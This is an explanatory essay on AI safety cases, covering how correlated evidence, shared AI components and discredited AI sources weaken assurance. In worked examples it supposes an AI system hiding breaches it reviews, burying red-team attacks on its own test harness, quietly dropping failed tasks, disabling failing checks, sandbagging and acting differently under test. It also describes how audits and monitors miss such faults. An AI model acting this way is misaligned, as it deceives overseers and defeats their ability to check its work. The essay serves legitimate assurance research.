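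If severe harm requires both abilities, a model that lacks either one cannot cause it, so the two sets of tests work as two legs. Both legs depend on that premise. If a model can cause severe harm with neither ability, the conclusion would not follow even if the tests were flawless.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, challenged that premise. Their six reviewers, who each worked about a day a week for three months, drew up their own list of ways in which a model inside the company could cause severe harm. The list includes these routes:

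- A model that helps to maintain the company's safety tests gradually weakens them, and a more capable successor then passes.
- Staff delegate so much to AI systems that they no longer understand their own software well enough to notice when something has gone wrong.
- An engineer lets a coding agent change the settings of a system close to live services. The change passes automated checks and a human reviewer approves it, but ordinary variation in traffic then sets off a widespread cloud outage.

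In the last route, the agent only needs to be able to write and modify code. The reviewers rate stealth and situational awareness as helpful but not necessary. The second route does not even require the model to have goals of its own.

Barrett and colleagues also looked for real events that contradict the premise. In July 2024, a faulty configuration update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, a harmful change got past the ordinary controls on a far-reaching system without anyone having to hide anything.

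The CrowdStrike example is the stronger of the two, because Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' threshold for severe economic harm, a loss of more than $1 billion from one incident. Both events directly contradict DeepMind's supporting claim that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. But both were accidents, and most of DeepMind's text concerns scheming. They are less direct evidence about a model that causes harm on purpose, since they don't show how often someone could deliberately cause severe harm without concealing it.

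Even so, they shift the burden of proof back to DeepMind. Barrett and colleagues found that DeepMind had supported the claim about oversight with little more than a short comparison between AI systems and employees. It had described three kinds of sabotage but published no structured hazard log and no argument that the list was complete. The reviewers also questioned how independent DeepMind's tests were of one another.

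The six reviewers had read DeepMind's argument before they developed their own routes to harm, so seeing a frame first does not prevent people from looking beyond it. But they set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, and few people do that when they check a colleague's list. At least one of the reviewers, Siddique, also knew the danger well.

Barrett and colleagues do not attribute DeepMind's premise to an AI system, and they describe the gaps as typical of the field. People can frame hazards too narrowly without AI, so the company can't ensure that its own frame is sound just by replacing the AI system with a human author.

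### When the AI-made list is the better one

An AI-made hazard list might well be more complete than a human one. People get tired and skip rows, and they also disagree. Siddique notes that five experienced engineers analysing the same system will produce five different fault trees, the diagrams that trace how failures combine into an accident. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models can complete STPA tasks with high accuracy, based on tests with analyses built by engineers and researchers.

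Software can also force a model to be systematic. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built an STPA tool that creates four blank entries for every command in a system, one for each way a command can be unsafe. The model must fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply. With models from five vendors, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system.

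This guarantees completeness only for the commands already in the analysis. Before the tool creates the blank entries, a language model lists the losses to avoid and describes who controls what, and nothing forces either to be complete. In the company's case, the model might omit the contractors from its description and the exposure of customer data from its list of losses. It could then fill every entry without mentioning the leaked addresses.

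The results also depend on the model. When Tetteh and colleagues used the tool to analyse its own design, a strong pair of models recovered all eight of the team's principles for governing such tools, while a weaker pair recovered three.

Such comparisons cannot settle whether AI-made lists are more complete, because they use someone's existing list as the answer key. A hazard that both lists omit does not count against either, and a real hazard that only the AI system found may count as a mistake. As Siddique points out, nobody can verify before deployment that an analysis has found every way a system could cause harm.

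If the objection is nevertheless right and the AI system's list raised *f* from 90% to 95%, the company was better off using the list. Once the AI system is discredited, sound tests for deleted files still count, because an engineer can judge whether deleting files would be harmful without knowing who put that hazard on the list. But if trust in the AI system was the only reason to believe the list was complete, the company no longer has a reason to believe that.

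Which harms are missing may depend on why the source lost trust. A careless source may have left out harms of any kind, while a deceptive one may have left out those that involve itself, such as its own access to the test harness. That omission would not show even if everything else on the list were accurate. The company can keep the red team's results for the three harms tested, but it can't conclude from them that the agent is safe until someone other than the source has looked for harms missing from the list.

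## How can the dependence between legs be assessed?

The company needs some idea of how likely the two legs are to fail together to decide how far it can still rely on the red team. It can start with its own records, which are easy to search but don't provide a probability. To estimate one, it needs expert judgement, measurements from similar systems or an experiment with planted faults, and each can mislead if the AI system was deceptive.

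### A table of who produced what

A provenance table has a row for each component of the evidence and a column for each leg. Suppose the company goes through its code history, tickets and access logs and fills in the table like this:

| Component | Automated tests | Red team | Common source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard list | AI system drafted it | Same list | AI system |
| Written policy | Security staff | Same policy | Security staff |
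| Choice of cases | AI system chose the 4,603 tasks | Team wrote 600 ideas, AI system ranked them | AI system |
| Set-up code | Company engineer | Copied from the automated tests | The engineer |
| Record of the agent's actions | Harness logger | Database's own connection log | None found |
| Oracle | AI system | A tester judged each attempt | None found |
| AI system's permission to change files | It had permission | No record either way | Unknown |
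| Signature | Test manager | Red team leader | None |

The rows other than the safety case show two links between the legs through the AI system. It drafted the hazard list for both legs, and its ranking determined which 240 of the 600 ideas the red team tried. Someone who reads only the safety case sees two different signatures and may take the legs to be separate. The policy and the set-up code also link the legs, although people wrote them. The AI oracle's tendency to ignore the last pages of long logs did not affect the red team's results, because a tester judged those attempts from the database's own records.

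Cho and Gupta recommend recording, for each item of evidence, who evaluated it, what data it came from, where the oracle originated and which kinds of failure it could detect. They suggest drawing a link between any two items with a common origin. A missing link may only mean that nobody documented the connection, so it does not prove that two items are independent.

Ghanem and Al-Bander have a stricter rule for gaps in the record. If a supplier won't reveal what an AI system is built from, an auditor should not count the system as different, because "unknown is not independent". By the same reasoning, the company should treat the permissions row as a link until it finds evidence that the AI system could not change the red team's files.

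The table should also show what was actually running. Ghanem and Al-Bander mention a package of safety filters that shipped with most of its rules silently switched off, so its name and version would have misled anyone who relied on them. A software inventory also won't reveal a misunderstanding that two people share.

### The beta factor

A provenance table shows where two legs could fail together but not how often they would. Engineers have long had the same problem with duplicated equipment, and one of their answers is the beta factor, from a model Karl Fleming published in 1975. The beta factor is the share of a component's failures whose cause also disables its duplicate.

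Suppose each of two pumps fails on one demand in a hundred, with a beta factor of 10%. A common cause then disables both pumps about once in a thousand demands. Separate faults disable both about once in 12,000 demands, so over nine-tenths of the joint failures have a common cause. Making each pump slightly more reliable would hardly reduce joint failures unless it also removed some of the common causes.

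Joint failures are usually too rare to count, so engineers estimate the beta factor with a checklist. The best-known one is in part 6 of IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems. Assessors score factors such as the separation between duplicate channels, the differences in their designs, staff training and environmental control. A higher score gives a lower beta factor. Ghanem and Al-Bander report that the standard gives an expected range of about 0.005 to 0.05 for diverse programmable electronics.

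A safety team could draw up similar questions about two legs and answer many of them from the provenance table. But the team would not know how to convert the answers into a beta factor. IEC 61508's scores were meant for equipment, and Ghanem and Al-Bander accept that nobody can yet estimate how often each component of an AI system causes shared misses.

### A floor that more reviewers cannot lower

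Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the beta factor to reviewers who look for faults in an AI system's work. In their common-shock model, each component that the reviewers share has some chance of making all of them miss the same fault. If these chances are *g*₁, *g*₂ and so on, and the components act independently of each other, the chance that at least one of them causes a shared miss is:

*g* = 1 − (1 − *g*₁)(1 − *g*₂)…

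When no shared component causes a miss, each reviewer may still miss the fault separately, with probability *q*. This gives three results:

- One reviewer misses a fault with probability *p* = *g* + (1 − *g*)*q*.
- All *k* reviewers miss it with probability *g* + (1 − *g*)*q*^*k*.
- The beta factor is *g*/*p*, the share of a reviewer's misses that have a common cause.

Suppose the company has several copies of an AI model reread the agent's logs, and each copy misses 10% of breaches. The shared model causes all the copies to miss 4% of breaches, and the shared software that feeds them the logs causes them all to miss 1%. Then *g* is 1 − (0.96 × 0.99), or about 5%, and the beta factor is about 0.5.

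| Reviewers | All miss, with these shared components | All miss, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 5.2% | 1% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 5.0% | 1 in 10 billion |

The second copy is useful, but the third adds almost nothing. About 5% of breaches will escape every copy, however many the company runs. One reviewer from a different source could help more than any number of extra copies, since two independent reviewers who each miss 10% of breaches would together miss only 1%.

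That 1% is an ideal. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's figures, the joint miss rate is still 4.9% after moving to a different supplier's model. Adding a program with fixed rules and several suppliers' models lowers it to 1.4%, but they assumed the beta factor behind this result instead of measuring it.

### From a panel's correlation to an effective number

When researchers have measured how strongly reviewers' errors correlate, they can express the result as an effective number of reviewers. If *n* reviewers have an average correlation of *ρ* between their errors, the effective number is:

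*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

The formula comes from survey sampling. Averaging over more reviewers makes a panel's error rate less variable, but less so when the reviewers are correlated. The effective number is the number of independent reviewers that would give the same variation.

The nine AI judges in Kohli's study had an average correlation of 0.39, so they were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or 2.18, independent judges. At the same correlation, ninety judges would be equivalent to only 2.5, and no panel of any size could exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

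Ghanem and Al-Bander use Kohli's panel to estimate a beta factor. They round the panel's effective number of judges to two, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. If each judge misses 10% of faults, their model gives a beta factor of 0.46 and a floor of 4.6% on the panel's miss rate. That beta factor is roughly ten times the top of the range expected for diverse electronics under IEC 61508, even though the judges came from seven model families. They call the comparison indicative because the judges rated text rather than auditing an agent.

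The floor of 4.6% is also less certain than it looks. Taiko Toeda, who replicated Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculations, pointed out that a correlation between pairs of reviewers cannot show whether a floor exists. Perhaps some faults defeat every reviewer because of a shared component. Alternatively, faults may vary smoothly in difficulty, in which case a large enough panel would eventually catch nearly all of them. Both explanations fit the same results for one and two reviewers:

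| Reviewers | All miss, if a shared component sets a floor | All miss, if difficulty varies smoothly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00% | 10.00% |
| 2 | 4.94% | 4.94% |
| 3 | 4.65% | 3.20% |
| 9 | 4.64% | 0.94% |

Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore now describe 4.6% as the highest floor consistent with the data. Their broader argument still holds if some faults defeat every reviewer from one source. For example, a hidden instruction might fool a whole model family. Researchers would need panels of at least three reviewers to measure the floor.

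The same table shows how the effective number can mislead. If nine judges count as two, someone might square the 10% miss rate and conclude that 1% of faults get past all nine. That estimate is about right if difficulty varies smoothly, but nearly five times too low if there is a floor. Cho and Gupta add that the formula does not directly apply when the correlation is unknown, so the company can't treat Kohli's figure as a measurement of its own red team and AI oracle.

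### Three grades and the weakest link

An auditor who can't measure the correlation between legs can still grade how the evidence was produced. Ghanem and Al-Bander give an audit separate grades from 0 to 3 for who controls the auditor, which components the auditor shares with the audited system, and how well the evidence resists tampering.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | Shared components | Evidence |
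|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | Same model, instructions, filters, tools and hosting | The system's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | Different model version, but shared tools, filters or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | An outside organisation that the audited party pays | Different model family, supplier and tools | Signed logs with an outside witness |
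| 3 | An organisation that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared learned component and a separate route to the data | Records from hardware that certifies which code produced them |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because someone seeking an undeserved good verdict needs to defeat only one of the three protections. Suppose the company pays an outside firm to recheck the 4,603 logs, and the firm uses the same AI model that served as the oracle. The recheck earns a 2 for control, a 0 for components and a 1 for evidence, so its overall grade is 0. Even if the firm is honest and the logs are trustworthy, the firm will still approve a breach that the model cannot recognise.

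Ghanem and Al-Bander illustrate the grades with an AI agent that checks purchase orders and invoices. In one arrangement, the company's internal audit team has a second agent from the same model family repeat the checks, using logs that the provider controls. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, this audit has a 5.9% chance of catching and reporting a fault that the first agent missed, for two of the four kinds of fault they consider. It has no chance of doing so for the other two, which are an operator rewriting the log and two agents secretly cooperating.

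The 5.9% figure is based on two stated assumptions rather than measurements. The calculation assumes that 90% of the second agent's misses have a common cause, which leaves it a 9.9% chance of catching what the first agent missed. It also assumes that an internal team would report 60% of what the second agent found, and 9.9% × 0.6 gives 5.9%. The result varied from 2.0% to 15.7% over the ranges tested for these two inputs. The calculation also leaves out anything the human auditors would discover themselves, so 5.9% shouldn't be quoted as the success rate of internal audit.

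Their comparison between arrangements is more useful, though it depends on similar assumptions. An outside firm that uses the audited agent's own model family has an 8.9% chance of catching and reporting the kind of fault it handles worst. An internal team with different components and certified records has a 51.6% chance, or 30.6% under a less generous assumption about those components. On these figures, a company that can make only one change should replace the shared model rather than the auditors.

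The overall grade loses a lot of this detail. Among arrangements with an overall grade of 1, the chance of catching the worst kind of fault ranges from 0% to 51.6%. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three grades. They also put the scores on a common scale and compared the lowest grade with the average for each of the 64 possible combinations. The average overstated the protection in 92% of combinations, and the lowest grade in 27%.

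None of the three grades shows whether a record is complete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a register of public web pages in which 74 readings stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most that the software would read. Even if signed and certified, those readings would have covered only the beginning of each page. The company's AI oracle had much the same fault when it ignored the end of long logs. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that each important record should also state whether the reading finished, which population it came from and what was left out.

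### Limits for unknown dependence

If the company has no estimate of dependence, it can still calculate the best and worst cases. Let the doubts about the two legs be *d*₁ and *d*₂. Both legs cannot fail more often than the better one does. They also have to fail together some of the time if their doubts add up to more than 1. These limits are known as Fréchet bounds:

max(0, *d*₁ + *d*₂ − 1) ≤ chance that both fail ≤ min(*d*₁, *d*₂)

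Bloomfield and Rushby explain what the limits mean for a safety case in terms of "concerns", which are the ways the claim could be false, each weighted by its probability. Each leg rules out some concerns, and the confidence from two diverse legs is the total weight of the concerns that at least one leg rules out. To calculate it, an assessor adds the two legs' confidences and subtracts the weight of the concerns that both rule out, which would otherwise be counted twice.

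Suppose the automated tests alone gave 94% confidence before the company lost trust in the AI system, and the red team alone gave 90%.

| What the red team rules out | Chance that both legs fail | Combined confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Only concerns that the tests already rule out | 6% | 94% |
| The same share of the remaining concerns as of all the others | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| Every concern that the tests leave | 0% | 100% |

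The middle row shows independence, where the doubts multiply. If the company knows nothing about how the legs are related, it can safely claim at most the 94% confidence that the better leg gives alone. Any defensible limit on the overlap raises that figure. For example, if the company could show that the red team's leg fails in at most 30% of the cases in which the tests fail, the joint doubt would be at most 1.8% and confidence at least 98.2%.

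The possible range of combined confidence is wider when the legs are weaker. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, two legs that each give 49% confidence could together give from 49% to 98%, and would give 74% if they were independent. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest trying several possible relationships between the legs and investigating further if the combined confidence changes enough to matter.

The lower limit also assumes that adding one leg leaves confidence in the other unchanged. This was not true in Littlewood and Wright's network, where adding verification could lower confidence. An assessor should therefore revise the confidence in each leg using everything known about the other before calculating the limits.

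For redundant legs, the result of Bloomfield and Rushby's method depends heavily on which relationship the assessor chooses between the legs. If three subclaims have confidence levels of 90%, 85% and 80%, assuming independence gives a combined confidence of 99.7%. If the concerns ruled out by the weaker two lie entirely within those ruled out by the strongest, the combined confidence is 90%. The doubt is more than thirty times greater in the second case, although the evidence is the same.

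Subjective Logic, a method that keeps uncertainty separate from belief and disbelief, also has different rules for independent and dependent sources. Suppose two sources each have 18 favourable observations and none against, which gives each an uncertainty of 10%. The rule for independent sources adds their observations together, lowering the uncertainty to about 5%. The rule for dependent sources averages the observations, so the uncertainty stays at 10%. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* explains when to use each rule, and warns that independence often fails in practice because several measurements rely on one dataset or one AI model. It leaves a systematic way of handling such shared sources to future work.

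### Should anyone put a number on confidence?

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA doubted that such calculations can be trusted. In *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (2016), they examined twelve methods and altered the published examples for many of them until the results became implausible. Bloomfield and Rushby describe several of these tests.

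In one example, Graydon and Holloway tested a method of calculating confidence on a safety argument that covers two hazards and relies on a claim that the list of hazards is complete. With 85% confidence in the list, the method gave 89.5% confidence that the system was safe. When they lowered confidence in the list to 0.01%, confidence in safety fell only to 86.4%. This drop is implausibly small, because an almost certainly incomplete list should greatly reduce confidence in safety.

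Another test exposed a weakness in averaging. Two subclaims with 95% and 50% confidence average 72.5%. Splitting the stronger subclaim into ten smaller ones, each with 95% confidence, raises the average to 90.9% without any new evidence. Averages can also hide a very weak subclaim among nineteen strong ones.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method handles these cases because it calculates confidence only after assessors have judged the argument logically sound. An argument with a nearly worthless hazard list would fail that check. If someone did the calculation anyway, the method would multiply by confidence in the list and give 0.009%. They consider the splitting example contrived, since ten small test campaigns should each earn less confidence than one large one. In the March 2026 edition of their report, they still maintain that the method withstands all of Graydon and Holloway's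 counterexamples.

The answer about the hazard list is convincing. When an AI system has framed the hazards, multiplying by confidence in the list is the same step as multiplying by *f*. The logical check protects less well against a weak subclaim, because somebody has to notice the weakness first. Before the engineer looked at the long logs, the company would have judged the AI oracle's rulings sound and used a high number for them in the calculation.

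Graydon and Holloway also worry that numbers suggest more precision than assessors have. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this danger and cite the Challenger disaster, in which managers relied on numerical risk estimates that did not reflect engineers' serious concerns. But words can mislead too, as when people understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion. The company could sensibly use these formulas to find out which assumptions about dependence would change its decision. A figure such as 99.4% would be of little use unless the company could defend the overlap assumed in calculating it.

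### Planting faults and counting shared misses

The most direct way to measure dependence is to plant known faults and count how many both legs miss. Suppose someone who works on neither leg edits 200 logs so that each contains a breach. The AI oracle and the red team's tester then judge all 200 without seeing each other's answers.

| | Tester catches it | Tester misses it |
|---|---|---|
| AI oracle catches it | 168 | 12 |
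| AI oracle misses it | 12 | 8 |

The oracle and the tester each miss 20 of the 200 breaches, or 10%. If their misses were independent, both would miss about two of the same breaches, but they both miss eight. The tester therefore misses 40% of the breaches that the oracle misses. The correlation between their misses is 0.33, and the beta factor would be 0.36 under the common-shock model.

Even 200 planted breaches leave a wide margin of error, because only the 20 that the oracle missed help show how often both legs miss the same breach. Both legs missed eight of those 20, so the true proportion could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 64%. If they had shared none of the 20, the company could still rule out only proportions above about 14%, at 95% confidence. Two good legs miss few faults, so assessing their independence requires planting many more.

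The kind of faults planted matters as much as the number. If all the planted breaches were in easy logs, two checkers who struggle with the same hard logs would appear independent. Whoever plants the faults should therefore include hard ones in realistic proportions, or report the results for easy and hard faults separately. Littlewood and colleagues thought negative correlation rather contrived, but an experiment with planted errors produced it, so a favourable result deserves some suspicion.

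Edited logs also test only the people and programs that read logs. To test the whole of each leg, the company could build versions of the agent with one known bad habit each, such as opening backups or copying customers' addresses into the repository. The red team and the automated tests would then try to catch each one. A habit that got past both would reveal a gap in the cases or the hazard list, which edited logs can't reveal. This takes far more work per fault, because each version has to go through both legs from the beginning.

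If the discredited AI system writes the faults, the experiment may share its blind spots. Faults written by the red team would favour the red team for the same reason. The company also needs logs with no breach in them, because an oracle that flags everything would catch every planted fault. Ghanem and Al-Bander point to a study that ran 2,940 evaluations of a verification tool on planted faults of four kinds and also tested it on 60 clean cases, where it raised no false alarms.

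That study did not involve AI agents, and Ghanem and Al-Bander say that the beta factor for AI auditors remains unmeasured. They propose planting faults in test agents, then having auditors that share components to different degrees look for them. The experiment would give a separate beta factor for each kind of fault. It would also test the current assumption that the grade for shared components predicts how often two reviewers fail together.

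### When a source behaves differently on the cases that matter

All these estimates assume that reviewers fail in the same way during measurement as in real use, which may not be true of a deceptive source.

Suppose the AI system hides one kind of breach, in which the agent edits its own test harness. As the oracle, it approves every log that contains such an edit. When it ranks the red team's ideas, it puts every attack of that kind near the bottom, so the team never tries one. It does honest work on everything else. An experiment with planted password thefts and database queries might find no correlation between the two legs, even though both would miss every edit to the test harness.

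Including many kinds of fault helps only if the right kind is among them. If the behaviour appears in one log in a thousand, a random sample of 500 logs has about a 61% chance of containing no example. If the AI system can tell planted faults from real ones, even an unlimited number of planted faults may reveal nothing.

The company can show this in its estimate by separating deliberate failures from ordinary ones. Let *h* be the probability that the AI system deliberately corrupted both legs, and let *r*₀ be the chance that the assumptions of both legs are false for ordinary reasons. Then:

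*r* = *h* + (1 − *h*)*r*₀

If *h* is 3% and *r*₀ is 0.5%, *r* is about 3.5%. Even if an experiment with planted faults reduced *r*₀ to almost zero, *r* would still be about 3%. This is the common-shock formula again, with the AI system as the shared component and *h* as the minimum value of *r*.

Records of what the AI system could access can lower *h* when a measured correlation cannot, so the row marked "Unknown" in the provenance table may matter more than any result from planted faults.

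Ghanem and Al-Bander's worst-case figures allow for the same danger. They model an auditor appointed by a regulator, with different components from the audited agent but access only to the provider's logs. It catches and reports an average of 46.5% of faults across the four kinds. It catches none of the two kinds that require tamper-resistant records to detect, and a deceptive system would choose one of those.

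### How many tests did DeepMind really have?

Dependence can also weaken the evidence within a single leg. One leg of DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro consisted of several stealth evaluations. The external reviewers concluded in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that these evaluations were "less independent than the raw count suggests". For example, five tests with an average correlation of 0.5 would count as fewer than two independent tests.

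In their main text, the reviewers used verbal grades instead of numerical estimates, partly because the evidence overlapped and partly because the required probabilities were too subjective. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it would lack such stealth in actual use.

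They also noted that DeepMind had given no proof that the model was not sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests). A model trying to appear incapable of stealth would have the same reason to fail every evaluation, however different the tasks, so running more of them would do little to rule out sandbagging.

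## How much support remains after the AI source is discredited?

When an AI source is discredited, the other leg of the safety argument keeps its old rating only if that rating never depended on the source. If the company's confidence in the red team's report depended on the AI system, discarding the automated tests is not enough. The company also has to recalculate how much support the report gives, and may find that very little remains.

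### Recalculating with an AI-written harness

The formulas for the least confidence that one or two legs can give show how large the mistake might be. Suppose an AI system wrote a test harness. The inputs here are invented:

- Each leg leaves a doubt of 5% even if everything it assumes is true. This is *a* in the formulas.
- Each leg also has assumptions of its own, such as that its tasks are realistic, and these have an 8% chance of being false.
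- The harness has a 2% chance of being unsound before the company discovers the problem, and a 50% chance afterwards.

The calculation assumes that the harness and the two sets of assumptions fail independently, and that an unsound harness makes every leg that uses it unsound. As before, it treats the claim as false if neither leg is sound.

If both legs use the harness, they fail together whenever it is unsound. They also fail together if it is sound but both legs' own assumptions are false. After the discovery, the chance of a joint failure is:

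*r* = 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.08 × 0.08) ≈ 0.503

Putting this into *a*(1 − *r*) + *r* gives a doubt of up to 52.8%. If only the automated tests use the harness, a joint failure also requires the red team's own assumptions to be false. The automated tests have a 0.54 chance of failing for either reason, and the red team's assumptions have a 0.08 chance of being false, so *r* is 0.54 × 0.08, or about 0.043.

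| Legs that support the claim | Highest doubt before | Highest doubt after |
|---|---|---|
| Both, and both use the harness | 7.5% | 52.8% |
| Red team alone, using the harness | 14.3% | 56.3% |
| Both, but only the automated tests use the harness | 5.7% | 9.1% |
| Red team alone, not using the harness | 12.6% | 12.6% |

A company that discards the automated tests but keeps its old rating for the red team will put its doubt at 14.3% at most. If the red team used the harness, the correct limit is 56.3%, almost four times as high. The red team's report looks the same in both cases, so the company can't tell from it which limit applies.

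If only the automated tests used the harness, far more support remains. The company's doubt is at most 9.1% if it keeps those tests at a reduced weight, and at most 12.6% if it discards them, which is equivalent to treating the harness as certainly unsound. The 9.1% limit is worth using only if someone can defend the 50% estimate, while the 12.6% limit doesn't depend on any estimate of how bad the harness is.

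These figures are limits, not forecasts. At a limit of 52.8%, the evidence no longer guarantees at least a 50% chance that the claim is true.

A human leg's rating can also depend on an AI system even if the leg uses none of the system's software. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that testing alone could never justify the failure rates that regulators require of passenger aircraft, so engineers combine it with prior confidence that the software has few or no critical faults. If all anyone knows about a system is that it has run for some number of hours without failing, it has about a 50% chance of running that long again without failing. An assessor who was already 95% confident that it had no critical faults can expect about ten times as many further hours without a critical failure.

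That prior confidence might come from an AI system's review of the code. In a simple version of the model, a system with faults fails at a constant but unknown rate. With 95% prior confidence, the chance of getting through the ten further periods is at least 96%. If the assessor stops trusting the review and prior confidence drops to 50%, that minimum falls to about 60% with the same test record. The human leg is then much weaker, even though people ran every test and no result has changed.

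### What the discovery reveals about the other leg

Even if the red team shared nothing with the AI system, the discovery may be a reason to trust the team less, because it may be a sign of the general misunderstanding that Bloomfield and Littlewood warned about.

A second invented example shows how large the effect could be. Before the discovery, the company thinks there is a 10% chance that its staff seriously misunderstand the agent's work. The red team's assumptions have a 44% chance of being false if they do and a 4% chance if they don't, which gives the overall 8% used above. The company also thinks its staff are four times as likely to rely on a bad AI source without noticing if they misunderstand the work.

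After the discovery, the chance of a serious misunderstanding is:

(0.1 × 4) / (0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 31%

The chance that the red team's assumptions are false rises from 8% to about 16%. This raises the upper limit on doubt, based on the red team's evidence alone, from 12.6% to 20.5%, even though nobody has found anything wrong with the team's work.

The same reasoning casts doubt on the earlier table. If a misunderstanding would affect the automated tests in the same way, the two legs' own assumptions had about a 2.1% chance of failing together from the start, rather than the 0.64% calculated by assuming independence. This dependence would have existed before the discovery, but the company now has a reason to look for it.

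How far to lower trust in the red team depends on whether a well-informed team would have made the same mistake. If the harness failed because of an obscure fault in a widely used software library, almost anyone could have missed it, and the red team's 8% should barely change. If the AI oracle approved logs without reading to the end and nobody checked for months, that is evidence of weak supervision at the company and a reason to trust the red team less. If the red team found the fault, the discovery could count in its favour.

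The company should also ask whether unfavourable evidence ever reached the people who signed the report. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, weighs a clean result by comparing how often a test would provoke harm from a dangerous model and from an acceptable one. If these rates are 90% and 10%, as in one of the paper's examples, a clean result divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine, which lowers an assessor's probability of danger from 50% to 10%.

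If an AI system writes up the campaign and hides the breaches in half of the campaigns that find any, the rates at which a breach reaches the report fall to 45% and 5%. A clean report then divides the odds by only about 1.7, and the same assessor ends at 37%. The company can't argue that half of the red team's 240 attempts are probably still good. As Kaur points out, testers plan each attempt using what they learned from the previous ones, so a whole campaign counts as one trial.

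Accurate data can mislead when they are reported selectively. *Reporting bias in trials of volume resuscitation with hydroxyethyl starch* discusses a trial of hydroxyethyl starch, a fluid that doctors use to replace lost blood volume, in 174 patients with sepsis. The published report described no significant differences between the groups, and some clinicians continued to recommend the fluid. But the report had presented the outcomes selectively, and the manufacturer's regulator received more complete data that suggested otherwise. Rechecking the published numbers would not have revealed the selective reporting.

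### Error, cheating and deception

The 50% chance of an unsound harness is the most important input in the first example, and it should depend on why the company lost trust. The next table varies only this input. The percentages in its second column are again invented and only illustrate the likely order.

| What the company has found | Chance that the harness is unsound | Highest doubt if both legs use it | Highest doubt if only the automated tests use it |
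|---|---|---|---|
| A local error, since repaired | 5% | 10.3% | 6.0% |
| Cheating on some results | 50% | 52.8% | 9.1% |
| Deception | 90% | 90.6% | 11.9% |

A local error justifies the smallest change if someone can explain its cause and extent. A company that has found a few wrong rulings but can't explain them does not yet know that the error is local.

If the AI system cheated, reviewers need to look where it had an incentive to cheat, which may include files nobody has complained about. For example, if it had to make the harness run without errors, it may have disabled the checks that kept failing.

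The table probably understates the damage when the AI source is discredited for deception, because it increases only the doubt about the harness. A deceptive system with access to the red team's files could have interfered with those too, which would increase doubt about the red team's own assumptions even if the team never used the harness.

Good behaviour in later tests does not fully restore trust in a source that might recognise the tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how Britain's AI Security Institute places models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company and checks whether they sabotage safety research. The institute also examines whether the models can distinguish a test from real use. An assessor needs both results, because a model that sabotages only real projects would pass the first check. In Kaur's terms,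 a procedure can reliably catch a known bad model and still miss one that behaves differently under test, so a clean result is weaker evidence than the calculation suggests.

### Does evidence stand whoever produced it?

Arguably, if the company can check the work, it should not downgrade evidence because of who produced it. A valid proof is valid even if a liar wrote it, and if the agent passes a test today, it passes regardless of who wrote the test.

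Evidence keeps its support after its source is discredited if the company can check it completely without trusting the author. Suppose the AI system wrote a proof that the program enforcing the agent's permissions meets its specification. A proof checker, a small program that verifies each step of a proof, can confirm the proof without any information about its origin, so the proof is still good evidence even though an AI system wrote it.

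However, a proof can't show that its specification is right, so one based on a policy that omits the backups would still leave every customer's address exposed. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that people also need reasons to trust the methods and tools.

Bloomfield and Rushby divide the use of evidence into two steps. The first supports a claim about something measured, such as "the tests ran every line of the code". The second infers something useful from that claim, such as "the program contains no unreachable code". Repeating the measurement can confirm the first claim, but the second needs an argument that the measurement is relevant. If the AI system supplied that argument, someone else has to assess it.

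Rerunning the automated tests has a similar limitation. Suppose the AI system originally tested the agent on 4,650 tasks, found that it overstepped in 47, and quietly removed them. The company then writes its own harness and reruns the remaining 4,603. If the agent behaves the same way each time, it passes them all. The results are accurate for those tasks, but the agent oversteps in about one in a hundred of the original tasks, ten times the rate in the company's claim.

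After a rerun, the company no longer has to trust the AI system's report of the results, but it still has to trust the system's choice of cases. Kaur explains that without an assumption linking those cases to real use, a clean result sets no limit on the rate of harm in deployment.

Better scoring also cannot recover information that the records no longer contain. Kaur uses the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory, to show that relabelling or aggregating a result cannot add information to it. If the company kept only the AI oracle's verdicts and not the full logs, a more sophisticated analysis of the verdicts cannot recover what only the logs recorded.

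When a source is discredited, its evidence of failure usually remains more useful than its evidence of success. If the discredited AI system reported that a certain ticket made the agent open the customer database, an engineer can send the same ticket and see whether it happens again. A reproduced breach shows that the agent can do this, whoever found it. The report that 4,603 other tasks caused no breach can't be confirmed this way, because its value depends on how the AI system chose the tasks and whether it omitted any. A company that discards everything the AI system produced may therefore lose the most useful warnings.

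Some evidence always depends on trust in its author. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, a claim that analysts have found all the hazards might rest on evidence that the analysts used a well-accepted method and applied it diligently. Diligence describes how someone did the work, so this part of the case loses its support when the author is no longer trusted.

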